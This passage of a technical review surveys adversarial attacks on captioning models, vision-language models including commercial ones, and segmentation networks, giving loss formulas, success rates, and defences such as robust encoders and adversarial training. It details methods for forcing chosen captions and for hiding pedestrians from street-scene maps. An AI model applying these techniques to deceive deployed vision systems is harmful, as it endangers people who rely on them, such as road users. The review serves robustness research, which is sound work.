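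A keyword attack succeeds if a chosen word, such as "dog", appears anywhere in the caption, so the attacker can use whichever position is easiest. A word-removal attack aims to remove a word, such as "knife" from "a man holding a knife". Some other word must score higher than "knife" at every position, but it can be any word. A test that only checks for "knife" would count "a man holding a blade" as a success.

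### The first attacks on captioning models

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Hongge Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced attacks that make a model write an exact caption or include chosen keywords. They tested their method, Show-and-Fool, on a model with a convolutional image encoder and a recurrent decoder. The exact-caption attack could use either the summed log-probabilities of the target words or a margin loss like the one Carlini and Wagner used for audio frames. The model wrote the exact target caption for about 96% of images.

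For a keyword $K$, the loss looks for the position where the word is closest to winning. If $z_r(k)$ is the model's score for word $k$ at position $r$, the loss is

$$L_K = \min_r \; \max\Big(\max_{k \neq K} z_r(k) - z_r(K),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ is a safety margin. For example, "dog" might trail the leading word by 4 points at the second position, 1.5 at the fifth and 3 at the seventh. The loss is 1.5, so the next step raises "dog" at the fifth position. With several keywords, two of them could compete for the same place, so the attack adds a large penalty to any position that another keyword already holds. There is no target sentence to supply the preceding words, so the attack uses the model's own current caption and updates it as the image changes.

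An attacker can also choose only some of the words and leave gaps for the rest, as in "a ___ ___ on a bed". *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning with Latent Variables* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) treats the missing words as latent variables, which are unknowns that the attack has to infer. The probability of the chosen words is a sum over all ways of filling the gaps, much as the CTC loss sums over alignments. But CTC can compute its sum quickly because it treats the frames' probabilities as independent, whereas each word of a caption depends on all the words before it. A practical method alternates between finding likely words for the gaps given the current image and changing the image to make the completed sentence more probable.

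Both attacks were on recurrent models, which transformers have since overtaken, as Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, points out.

### A few patches that work on many images

Parekh attacked BLIP, a transformer captioning model from Salesforce, with one universal perturbation for each target word. BLIP's encoder cuts an image of 384 by 384 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. CaptionFool changes only seven of these squares, or about 1.2% of the image, and puts the same content in the same places on every image. (Parekh counts 577 patches, but the image has only 576. The extra one is probably the summary token that such encoders add.)

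The encoder uses attention to set how much each patch influences the others. To choose which patches to alter, Parekh ranked them by attention in a batch of photographs and kept the positions that most often came near the top. Parekh then optimised the pixels in those positions to make BLIP more likely to write "a picture of a" followed by the target word. An extra loss term acted on the attention itself. Parekh computed the perturbation from 20 photographs and tested it on 50 new ones from a different dataset.

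With seven patches, the reported success rate averaged 94% for ordinary words, 96% for offensive words and 95% for slurs that people use to evade moderation filters. With three patches, the averages were 52%, 61% and 46%. Some of these averages don't match the individual results. The 11 offensive words that Parekh lists average 93% with seven patches and 45% with three.

Parekh describes the result as producing arbitrary target captions but does not define success. The printed examples suggest that a caption counted as a success if it contained the target word. For the target "bottle", one caption was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which contains the word but is not the sentence the attack was optimising towards. With 50 test images, each word's success rate is also fairly uncertain. A result of 47 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%.

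The attack changes only a few patches, but they are visible as squares of noise because Patch-Fool, the earlier attack that Parekh adapted, places no limit on how much each pixel can change. Parekh also tested a version that spreads the change across the image, which had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for similar success rates. The attack is white-box, and Parekh tested it only on BLIP, so it is unclear whether the patches would affect any other model.

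### White-box attacks on LLaVA

Many recent captioning systems are vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a large language model through a small network called a projector. LLaVA, a widely studied open example, usually uses CLIP as its encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP to represent an image and its caption by similar lists of numbers, called features.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran a targeted attack on LLaVA with the summed loss and 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They used 25 photographs with three target captions each. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, success approached 100% at both budgets, 4/255 and 8/255. The larger budget lets each colour value change by about 3% of its range. They don't specify in their description of the test how closely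 the caption had to match the target. With 75 attacks per model, each result changes the success rate by 1.3 percentage points.

This experiment is the closest recent counterpart to Show-and-Fool, and suggests that newer and much larger language models have not made targeted captioning attacks harder. The language model still gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so an attacker who controls the encoder's output can control much of the description.

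### Robust image encoders

FARE is a method for making CLIP's features harder to change. It fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on adversarial images while keeping the features close to the original ones. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, FARE minimises the average over training images of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

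The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that moves the features furthest from the original encoder's features for the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. This resembles the penalty in TransferBreaker, the defence for fine-tuned speech recognisers. Since the new features stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the FARE encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model.

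Malik and colleagues argue that this compatibility limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead built LLaVA around AdvXLCLIP-L, a public encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start on web-scale image and caption data. In a second version, they also trained the projector and language model on adversarial images. The table shows caption quality, measured by CIDEr, on 500 COCO photographs under untargeted attacks. CIDEr can exceed 100 on the scale they use. The strongest attack uses several correct captions for each image and attacks the most resistant images again.

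| Image encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Auto-PGD, 4/255 | Auto-PGD, 8/255 | Strongest attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 |

The targeted results follow the same pattern. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. Both versions with AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the targeted attacks. The FARE figures come from a copy that Malik and colleagues retrained for larger images, so they may differ from the original encoder's results.

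These results support using AdvXLCLIP-L, but they don't show that FARE's compatibility requirement is the main problem. FARE was fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is much smaller than AdvXLCLIP-L's training set, so the amount and type of training data could also explain the gap.

Adversarial training of LLaVA itself helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the average CIDEr on clean images from two caption datasets fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced it almost to zero. Updating the robust encoder during this training lowered the average under the strongest attack to 35.1, compared with 43.5 when the encoder stayed fixed.

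Robust encoders can also make a model less accurate about what is in an ordinary image. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, LLaVA scored 86.4 with CLIP and 77.1 with FARE. An adversarially trained LLaVA with the more robust encoder scored 84.8, so most of that loss seems avoidable.

Adding random noise to the image before the model sees it is a defence that takes less computation. In untargeted tests, this raised the ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models, and it reduced performance on clean images only slightly. It worked even when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image. The noise moved the attacked image's features back towards those of the clean image, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. However, Malik and colleagues say that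 the noise does not protect against an attacker who has full knowledge and adapts to the defence. Adding a warning about manipulated images to the prompt helped only slightly.

### Attacking the encoder alone

An attacker can leave out the language model and work only with the encoder. The attack takes a second image that shows the desired content and changes the first image until its features resemble those of the second. If $x_{tar}$ is the target image, the simplest version is

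$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_{tar})\big\|_2^2$$

The loss contains no words, so the attacker can choose what the caption describes but not its wording. The language model might write "a dog asleep on a bed" or "a small pet resting indoors" for the same features.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this approach on four open models, pairing 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target photographs. The attack used each model's own encoder, so it required white-box access to that encoder. The encoders held 1.6% to 18% of their models' parameters, so the attack needed much less computation than one through the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL, it took about 100 seconds per image, while a whole-model attack had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

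Granite-4.0-micro, a small language model, evaluated the results. For targeted attacks, it classified whether the new description and the target had the same main idea, object or action. The budgets in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the smallest is larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) that Malik and colleagues used.

| Model | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 |
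|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Disrupting a description was much easier than choosing a new one. But the success rates for untargeted attacks may be too high, because Zini and colleagues report no comparison with random noise. An attack counted as successful if the judge labelled two one-sentence descriptions as different in meaning, which could happen even if both were accurate but one mentioned a dog and the other a garden.

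The reported success rates may understate how often targeted attacks can succeed. Any perturbation that fits within a budget of 0.05 also fits within 0.20, so a perfect attack would never do worse with the larger budget. Yet when the budget quadrupled, success rose only slightly on FastVLM and did not rise on Phi-3.5-Vision. This suggests that the main limit on these two models was the optimisation, which ran for only 50 steps. A longer or better attack might change Zini and colleagues' conclusion that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks.

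Zini and colleagues attacked a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL that uses the same image encoder as the 72-billion-parameter version. A perturbation computed on the smaller model might therefore work on the larger one, but they left transfer between models for later work.

### Attacks that include the projector

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, added part of the projector to the attack. They used a Q-Former, a projector that summarises an image in 32 sets of features, from an early stage of training, before its developers had connected it to a language model. At that stage, the Q-Former can already compare images with text and generate captions, so the attack can use the target caption directly. The loss has three terms, which bring the image's features closer to the caption, make the Q-Former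 more likely to write the caption, and make it more likely to classify the image and caption as a pair. The caption-writing term contributed most.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random COCO caption as its target, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. GPT-4 classified each attack as completely successful, only misleading the model, or failed. The table counts only complete successes.

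| Model | Type of projector | Best earlier attack | Attack with the Q-Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA | Linear | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Linear | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Cao and colleagues call the attack black-box, but they always computed it on the same pretrained image encoder that the victim model used. Their results show what an attacker can do after learning which public encoder a system contains, which is closer to the grey zone that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The attack succeeded less often on the two models without a Q-Former, though these also use a different image encoder.

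Cao and colleagues also used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar each caption was to its target. On BLIP-2, the attack raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.83. The 0.48 is for clean images paired with random captions, so a score near 0.5 can mean no real resemblance.

They give success rates for commercial models only on question answering, where the attack tried to change one answer, such as the colour of a coat. It succeeded for 16.6% of 500 images on GPT-4, and its best rate on Gemini 2.5 was 10.6%. For descriptions, they show two examples from GPT-4. In one, the target was a dog lying on a bed with a pillow, and GPT-4 described a tiled bench with a small dog curled up on a red cushion. The dog came from the attack, but the description would fail an exact-match test.

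JPEG compression cut the question-answering attack's success rate on BLIP-2 from 83.3% to 22.2%, and cleaning the image with a diffusion model cut it to 6.9%. Cao and colleagues don't describe adapting the attack to counter these defenses, so an attacker who expected them might do better.

### Closed models

If the victim's encoder is unknown, the attacker can compute the perturbation on several public encoders and hope that it transfers. The usual objective is the average cosine similarity between the features of the altered image and those of the target image:

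$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(\phi_m(x+\delta),\, \phi_m(x_{tar})\big)$$

Here $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ are the public encoders, and a cosine of 1 means two sets of features point in the same direction. The attack relies on encoders from different developers representing the same content in similar ways. Using several encoders makes the perturbation less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

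Early versions of these attacks often failed on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that the perturbations in the failed attacks were spread almost evenly over the image and contained little recognisable detail. The models sometimes described the altered images as "blurry" or "abstract", which suggests that they detected the change but could not interpret it.

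M-Attack crops a random part of the altered image at each step, enlarges it to full size and matches its features to those of the target image. Each crop covers at least half the image, so consecutive crops overlap. The perturbation has to suggest the target's content in many different views, and its details build up around the centre of the picture. Matching only whole images gave the highest similarity on the public encoders but the worst transfer to other models, which suggests that the perturbation had fitted those encoders too closely.

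Li and colleagues report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, using three versions of CLIP as the public encoders. They scored the descriptions by checking for keywords and by using GPTScore, an automatic similarity score. By either measure, a description can count as a success if it shares the target's main content but few of its words.

Later attacks match parts of the image as well as the whole. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) group an image's patch features into clusters and pair them with similar clusters in the target image. The method gives uncertain pairs less weight, because some clusters have no good counterpart and forcing a match would push the image in a misleading direction. It also varies brightness and colour balance during the optimisation,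 for the same reason that M-Attack varies the crop.

Attackers may not need a separate perturbation for each image they alter. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports using one perturbation per target image across many photographs. By the paper's main measure, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded for 85.5% of the photographs used to compute the perturbation and 61.7% of new ones. A keyword test gave a lower rate of 52.0% for the new photographs.

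The required similarity can matter far more than that. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares several attacks on 1,000 image pairs and includes a strict test that requires a similarity score of 0.9. The table gives the strict-test success rates of M-Attack, FOA-Attack (the earlier version of the method by Jia and colleagues) and the new method, FRA-Attack. The last column gives FRA-Attack's average similarity score.

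| Closed model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | FRA-Attack | FRA-Attack, average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 12.1% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.46 |

The similarity required for success probably changed between the two tests, so the fall in M-Attack's success rate from over 90% on GPT-4o to under 1% on GPT-5.4 doesn't show that newer models are far more robust. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. On the same strict test, FRA-Attack succeeded on 15.0% of images with the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3% with that of GPT-5.4.

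*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports much higher success rates on recent models, 69.2% for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7. A better attack may explain part of the difference, but no attack in the table above passed the strict test more than 12.1% of the time on either Claude 4.6 model. The higher rates probably include many descriptions that share the target's main object or setting but differ in other details. They are good evidence that an attacker can mislead recent commercial models about what an image shows, but not that the attacker can choose the sentence those models write.

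## How are segmentation maps corrupted or replaced?

An attacker with white-box access can make an ordinary segmentation model mislabel almost every object in a photograph, output a map of a different scene, or omit a single class, such as pedestrians, while leaving most of the map unchanged. The perturbations are often too faint to notice. Adversarial training makes models harder to attack, but early tests overstated the benefit because they used weak attacks.

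### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats a segmentation map as many separate classifications that share one perturbation. Its algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), first chooses a wrong class for every pixel by shuffling the list of classes once per image. For example, all the "dog" pixels might get the target "train" and the "sofa" pixels the target "bus".

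DAG then runs the model and finds the set $T_m$ of pixels that still have their correct label. For each of these pixels $i$, it computes how to raise the score $f$ of the wrong class $l'_i$ and lower that of the correct class $l_i$, and it adds up the results:

$$r_m = \sum_{i \in T_m} \big[\nabla_x f_{l'_i}(x_m, i) - \nabla_x f_{l_i}(x_m, i)\big]$$

At each step, the attack scales $r_m$ so that no colour value changes by more than 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, adds it to the image and runs the model again. A pixel leaves the set once the model gives it any wrong label, and returns if the model labels it correctly again. The attack stops when the set is empty or after 200 steps.

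The test used 736 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes of everyday objects plus a background class. DAG cut the mIoU of one network, FCN-VGG, from 65.49% to 4.09%, and that of a smaller one, FCN-Alex, from 48.04% to 3.98%. It took an average of 54 steps on FCN-VGG and 32 on FCN-Alex. DAG doesn't limit the size of the perturbation in advance, but the typical change per pixel was only about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one of the 255 brightness levels. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbations left mIoU almost unchanged from its original values, at 65.47% and 48.04%, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise rather than the amount.

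The remaining 4% probably comes from the background class rather than from objects the models still recognised. For simplicity, Xie, Wang and colleagues did not attack background pixels. If the background class kept an IoU of 86% and all 20 object classes fell to zero, the average over 21 classes would be 4.1%.

### One perturbation that hides pedestrians

DAG computes a new perturbation for every image, which is impractical against a moving car. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a camera that takes 20 images a second. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Metzen, Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for universal perturbations, which can be reused across images. They attacked the FCN-8s network on Cityscapes, the dataset of street scenes that Cisse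 and colleagues also used to test Houdini.

One attack used a perturbation meant to make the segmentation network return the same false street scene for every image. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, 91.0% of the pixels in new images matched the false scene, and with 2/255, 60.9% did. Some of these pixels would have matched without an attack, because most Cityscapes images have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. The perturbation looked like a faint drawing of the false scene, with horizontal and vertical edges where that scene had buildings and fences.

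The second attack tried to hide all pedestrians and leave everything else alone. To make a target map for each training image, Metzen and colleagues took the network's own map and gave every pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest pixel that was not a pedestrian. Pedestrians cover so few pixels that a plain sum of losses mostly rewards keeping the rest of the map unchanged. They therefore gave the pedestrian pixels $P$ a weight $\omega$ and the other pixels $B$ a weight $1-\omega$:

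$$L = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\omega \sum_{i \in P} L_i + (1-\omega) \sum_{i \in B} L_i\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels and $L_i$ is the loss of pixel $i$. The table shows the effect of the weight on new images, with a budget of 10/255.

| Weight ω on pedestrian pixels | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
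| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

At the highest weight, the attack hid most pedestrians but also changed 14% of the other pixels, or roughly 70,000 in a map of 1,024 by 512. The result looked patchy, and Metzen and colleagues expect that anyone who looked closely would become suspicious. On street scenes from another dataset, CamVid, the same perturbation hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and left 79.6% of the others unchanged.

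Perturbations computed for a single image performed nearly perfectly on both measures. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* shows similar examples in which pedestrians or cars disappear from the map and the other classes stay intact. Such a map is harder to recognise as wrong than a scrambled one. In all these tests, the researchers added the perturbation to the digital image, which is much easier than changing what a camera records.

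### Why plain PGD wastes effort

Plain PGD maximises the sum of the losses over all pixels, including those that are already wrong. Suppose an attack on a 100-pixel image has already changed the labels of 90 pixels. Each of these has a loss of 5, and each of the 10 pixels that are still correct has a loss of 0.3. The wrong pixels contribute 450 to the total and the correct ones 3, so more than 99% of the loss comes from pixels that the attacker no longer needs to change.

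PGD follows the gradient of the loss, where the imbalance is almost as large as in the loss itself. If the model gives a pixel's true class the probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. A loss of 5 means that $p$ is about 0.007 and the gradient has size 0.99, while a loss of 0.3 means that $p$ is about 0.74 and the gradient has size 0.26. The 90 wrong pixels therefore supply about 97% of the total, so most of each step goes into making them even more wrong.

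Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, observed the same thing in real attacks, where pixels that were already misclassified dominated the loss. DAG avoids this by ignoring those pixels, but Gu and colleagues found that some of them return to their correct labels after a few steps, because nothing in the loss keeps them misclassified.

### Three ways to weight the pixels

SegPGD gives correct pixels more weight at first and then gradually evens out the weights. If $C$ is the set of pixels with correct labels and $W$ the set with wrong ones, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

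$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N} \sum_{i \in C} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i \in W} L_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

In a 100-step attack, $\lambda$ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and just under 0.5 at the end. DAG is roughly the case where $\lambda$ stays at 0. In the example above, with 90 wrong and 10 correct pixels, the correct pixels would supply the whole gradient at the first step and 8% at step 51, which is still more than the 3% under plain PGD. Most of the benefit comes early in the attack.

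Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, use a weight that changes smoothly with the model's confidence. It is the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities $\mathbf{p}_i$ and the true label, written as a vector $\mathbf{y}_i$ with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$L = \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{y}_i)\, L_i, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{y}_i) = \frac{p_{i,\text{true}}}{\|\mathbf{p}_i\|_2}$$

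If the example has only two classes, each correct pixel gets a weight of 0.94 and each wrong one gets 0.007. The 10 correct pixels then supply about 80% of the gradient. This calculation treats the weights as constants within each step. If the attacker differentiated through them, a very wrong pixel would contribute roughly $-p\log p$ to the loss, which grows as $p$ rises from near zero, so the attack would push the pixel back towards its correct label.

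CosPGD also works on models with continuous outputs, such as those that estimate motion or sharpen blurred photographs, because its cosine weight doesn't require predictions to be clearly right or wrong.

TsallisPGD, the attack by Matyasko and colleagues, changes the loss itself. For a pixel whose true class has the probability $p$, the loss is

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^{\,1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, this factor approaches 1 and the attack becomes plain PGD. At $q = -2$, the factor is $p^3$, which is 0.41 for the correct pixels in the example and about 0.0000003 for the wrong ones.

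The value of $q$ also determines which pixels have the most influence. These are the pixels where the model gives the true class a probability of roughly $(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.75 at $q = -2$ and 0.5 at $q = 0$. Matyasko and colleagues found that no single $q$ was best for every model and budget, so their attack raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1. It starts by focusing on pixels that the model labels correctly with some confidence and ends as plain PGD.

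### The attacks on the same models

Matyasko and colleagues compared these attacks, giving each 300 steps and Auto-PGD's automatic step sizes. They included MaskedPGD, an attack from Croce and colleagues that, much like DAG, skips pixels the model already misclassifies. The table shows mIoU for six of the 21 settings. DDCAT and PIR-AT are two kinds of adversarial training, and the other models were trained without it.

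| Model, dataset and budget | No attack | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | MaskedPGD | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 68.6% | 12.9% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSPNet, VOC, 0.5/255 | 85.9% | 11.2% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PSPNet with DDCAT, VOC, 1/255 | 76.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| UPerNet with PIR-AT, VOC, 8/255 | 75.2% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 40.4% | 39.0% |
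| UPerNet with PIR-AT, VOC, 12/255 | 75.2% | 23.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| Segmenter with PIR-AT, ADE20K, 8/255 | 28.6% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 7.6% |

Plain PGD was the weakest attack in 18 of the 21 settings, so weighting clearly helps. The choice of weighting matters much less. TsallisPGD had the lowest or joint-lowest mIoU in 13 settings, but it never beat the best of the other attacks by more than 0.4 points. Its main advantage is that it was close to the best in every setting.

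CosPGD's lead over SegPGD depends on the model. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked an undefended DeepLabV3 with 100 steps at 8/255, and its mIoU fell to 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. Matyasko and colleagues also found that CosPGD beat SegPGD on every undefended model they tested. On the adversarially trained UPerNet for VOC, however, SegPGD did slightly more damage at all three budgets.

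MaskedPGD beat SegPGD in all 12 tests on PSPNet, which is surprising because Gu and colleagues had found that ignoring pixels that were already misclassified worked badly. The step size may explain the difference. Gu and colleagues changed each colour value by a fixed 0.01 per step, about a third of their budget. Auto-PGD takes smaller steps when progress stalls, which probably lets fewer pixels return to their correct labels.

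### Models that only seemed robust

DDCAT, published in 2021, introduced adversarial training for segmentation. Gu and colleagues attacked the released DDCAT models with more steps of plain PGD at 8/255. They also tested a PSPNet they had trained on three-step PGD attacks.

| PSPNet model | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDCAT, VOC | 75.9% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
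| DDCAT, Cityscapes | 71.9% | 24.4% | 20.9% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| Three-step PGD training, Cityscapes | 71.3% | 28.8% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The third model looked more robust than the other Cityscapes model after 10 attack steps, but was far weaker after 100. The type of attack can matter even more than the number of steps. The DDCAT model for VOC still had an mIoU of 67.8% under DeepFool, an older attack designed for classifiers.

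Even 100 steps of PGD fell far short of the worst case. Gu and colleagues measured 10.5% on VOC and 13.0% on Cityscapes for PSPNet with DDCAT at a budget of 8/255, but Matyasko and colleagues reduced those figures to 1.1% and 1.5% with a budget of only 1/255. A larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, so if both groups tested the same released weights, which seems likely, the true figures at 8/255 can't be much above 1%.

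DDCAT did help against extremely small perturbations. With perturbations limited to 0.25/255, the strongest attack on Cityscapes left an mIoU of 32.1% with DDCAT and 5.0% without it. But that limit is a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would normally erase the perturbation.

Testing models with too few attack steps can also give the wrong robustness ranking. Agnihotri and colleagues found that PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD, but less robust after five or more.

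To make such mistakes less likely, Croce and colleagues proposed testing models with SEA, an ensemble of attacks that use different losses. SEA combines the results of these attacks, which include MaskedPGD, to estimate the worst case. Different images are vulnerable to different losses, so a model can resist any one attack fairly well and still be vulnerable to the combination. A similar ensemble, AutoAttack, is a standard test for image classifiers.

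Matyasko and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained UPerNet for VOC using their own loss with six fixed values of $q$, then combined the results using SEA's method. At 8/255, the best single value reduced mIoU to 40.0%, and the combination reduced it to 36.3%. At 12/255, the best single value reduced it to 10.2% and the combination to 7.3%. The combination needs several times as much computation, but that is usually practical for an evaluator.

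UPerNet trained with PIR-AT, Croce and colleagues' method, held up much better than the DDCAT models. No single attack by Matyasko and colleagues reduced its mIoU on VOC below 64.7% at 4/255, four times the budget at which DDCAT failed. UPerNet is also a newer architecture than PSPNet, which may explain part of the difference. On ADE20K, a dataset with many more kinds of scene and object, the same architecture's mIoU fell from 31.8% to 18.9% at 4/255 and about 7% at 8/255.

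### What adversarial training costs

In adversarial training for segmentation, as Gu and colleagues describe it, each step usually splits a batch of images in half, attacks one half using the current model, and then updates the model on both halves.

The attack makes training slow. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step on the same images, because both run the network forwards and backwards. With three attack steps, the attacked half of the images needs about four times the usual computation and the other half needs the usual amount, so training takes about 2.5 times as long. With seven steps it takes about 4.5 times as long, and with 100 it would take about 50 times as long. Developers therefore train on short attacks, and an attack that does more damage in a few steps should produce a more robust model. Croce and colleagues reduce the computation by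 starting from an encoder that has already had adversarial training as an image classifier.

Gu and colleagues compared training on PGD with training on SegPGD. The table shows PSPNet's mIoU on clean images and under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.6% | 3.4% | 74.0% | 0.3% |
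| PGD, 3 steps | 74.5% | 13.9% | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.4% | 14.5% | 71.0% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 75.0% | 17.0% | 69.9% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.5% | 19.2% | 70.2% | 23.1% |

Adversarial training lowered clean mIoU by one to about four points. SegPGD made a large difference only on Cityscapes with three steps. Increasing plain PGD from three to seven steps helped more there, but also slowed training.

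Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, propose training on an attack called EroSeg. It starts with correct pixels that the model is less than 80% confident about, because these are the easiest to change. The confidence limit then rises at each step $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

The limit rises from 91% after one step to 96% after two and 99.9% after seven, so the attack spreads from uncertain pixels to nearly all the correct ones. Song and colleagues argue that segmentation models use the surrounding pixels to correct local errors, and that changing the uncertain pixels first removes this support. The attack also weights object pixels more heavily than background pixels (0.7 compared with 0.3). TsallisPGD moves in roughly the opposite order, from more confident pixels to less confident ones, and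 neither paper compares the two attacks.

The next table shows their results for training with seven attack steps. The figures under attack come from 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. RP-PGD is a 2025 attack that concentrates on the regions and boundaries of objects.

| Training | DeepLabV3 on VOC, clean | Attacked | PSPNet on Cityscapes, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 5.5% | 59.2% | 2.8% |
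| PGD | 65.8% | 25.1% | 49.6% | 20.7% |
| SegPGD | 67.9% | 24.6% | 44.3% | 16.0% |
| CosPGD | 66.1% | 25.1% | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| RP-PGD | 69.3% | 26.0% | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| EroSeg | 71.5% | 26.6% | 51.6% | 21.4% |

EroSeg training gave the best results in both columns, but it improved clean accuracy more than robustness. Song and colleagues report that its attacked mIoU averaged 34.0% over all their seven-step tests, compared with an average of 31.5% for the four older methods. The best of those four, RP-PGD, averaged 32.7%, so EroSeg's lead over it is a little over one point.

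The two studies' results for SegPGD conflict. In Song and colleagues' tests, training on SegPGD gave a lower mIoU than training on plain PGD in seven of eight comparisons under 20-step attacks. They also found a much larger loss of clean accuracy, almost 17 points in the worst case. Their standard PSPNet scored 59.2% on Cityscapes, compared with 74.0% for Gu and colleagues, so differences in the basic training may explain part of the conflict.

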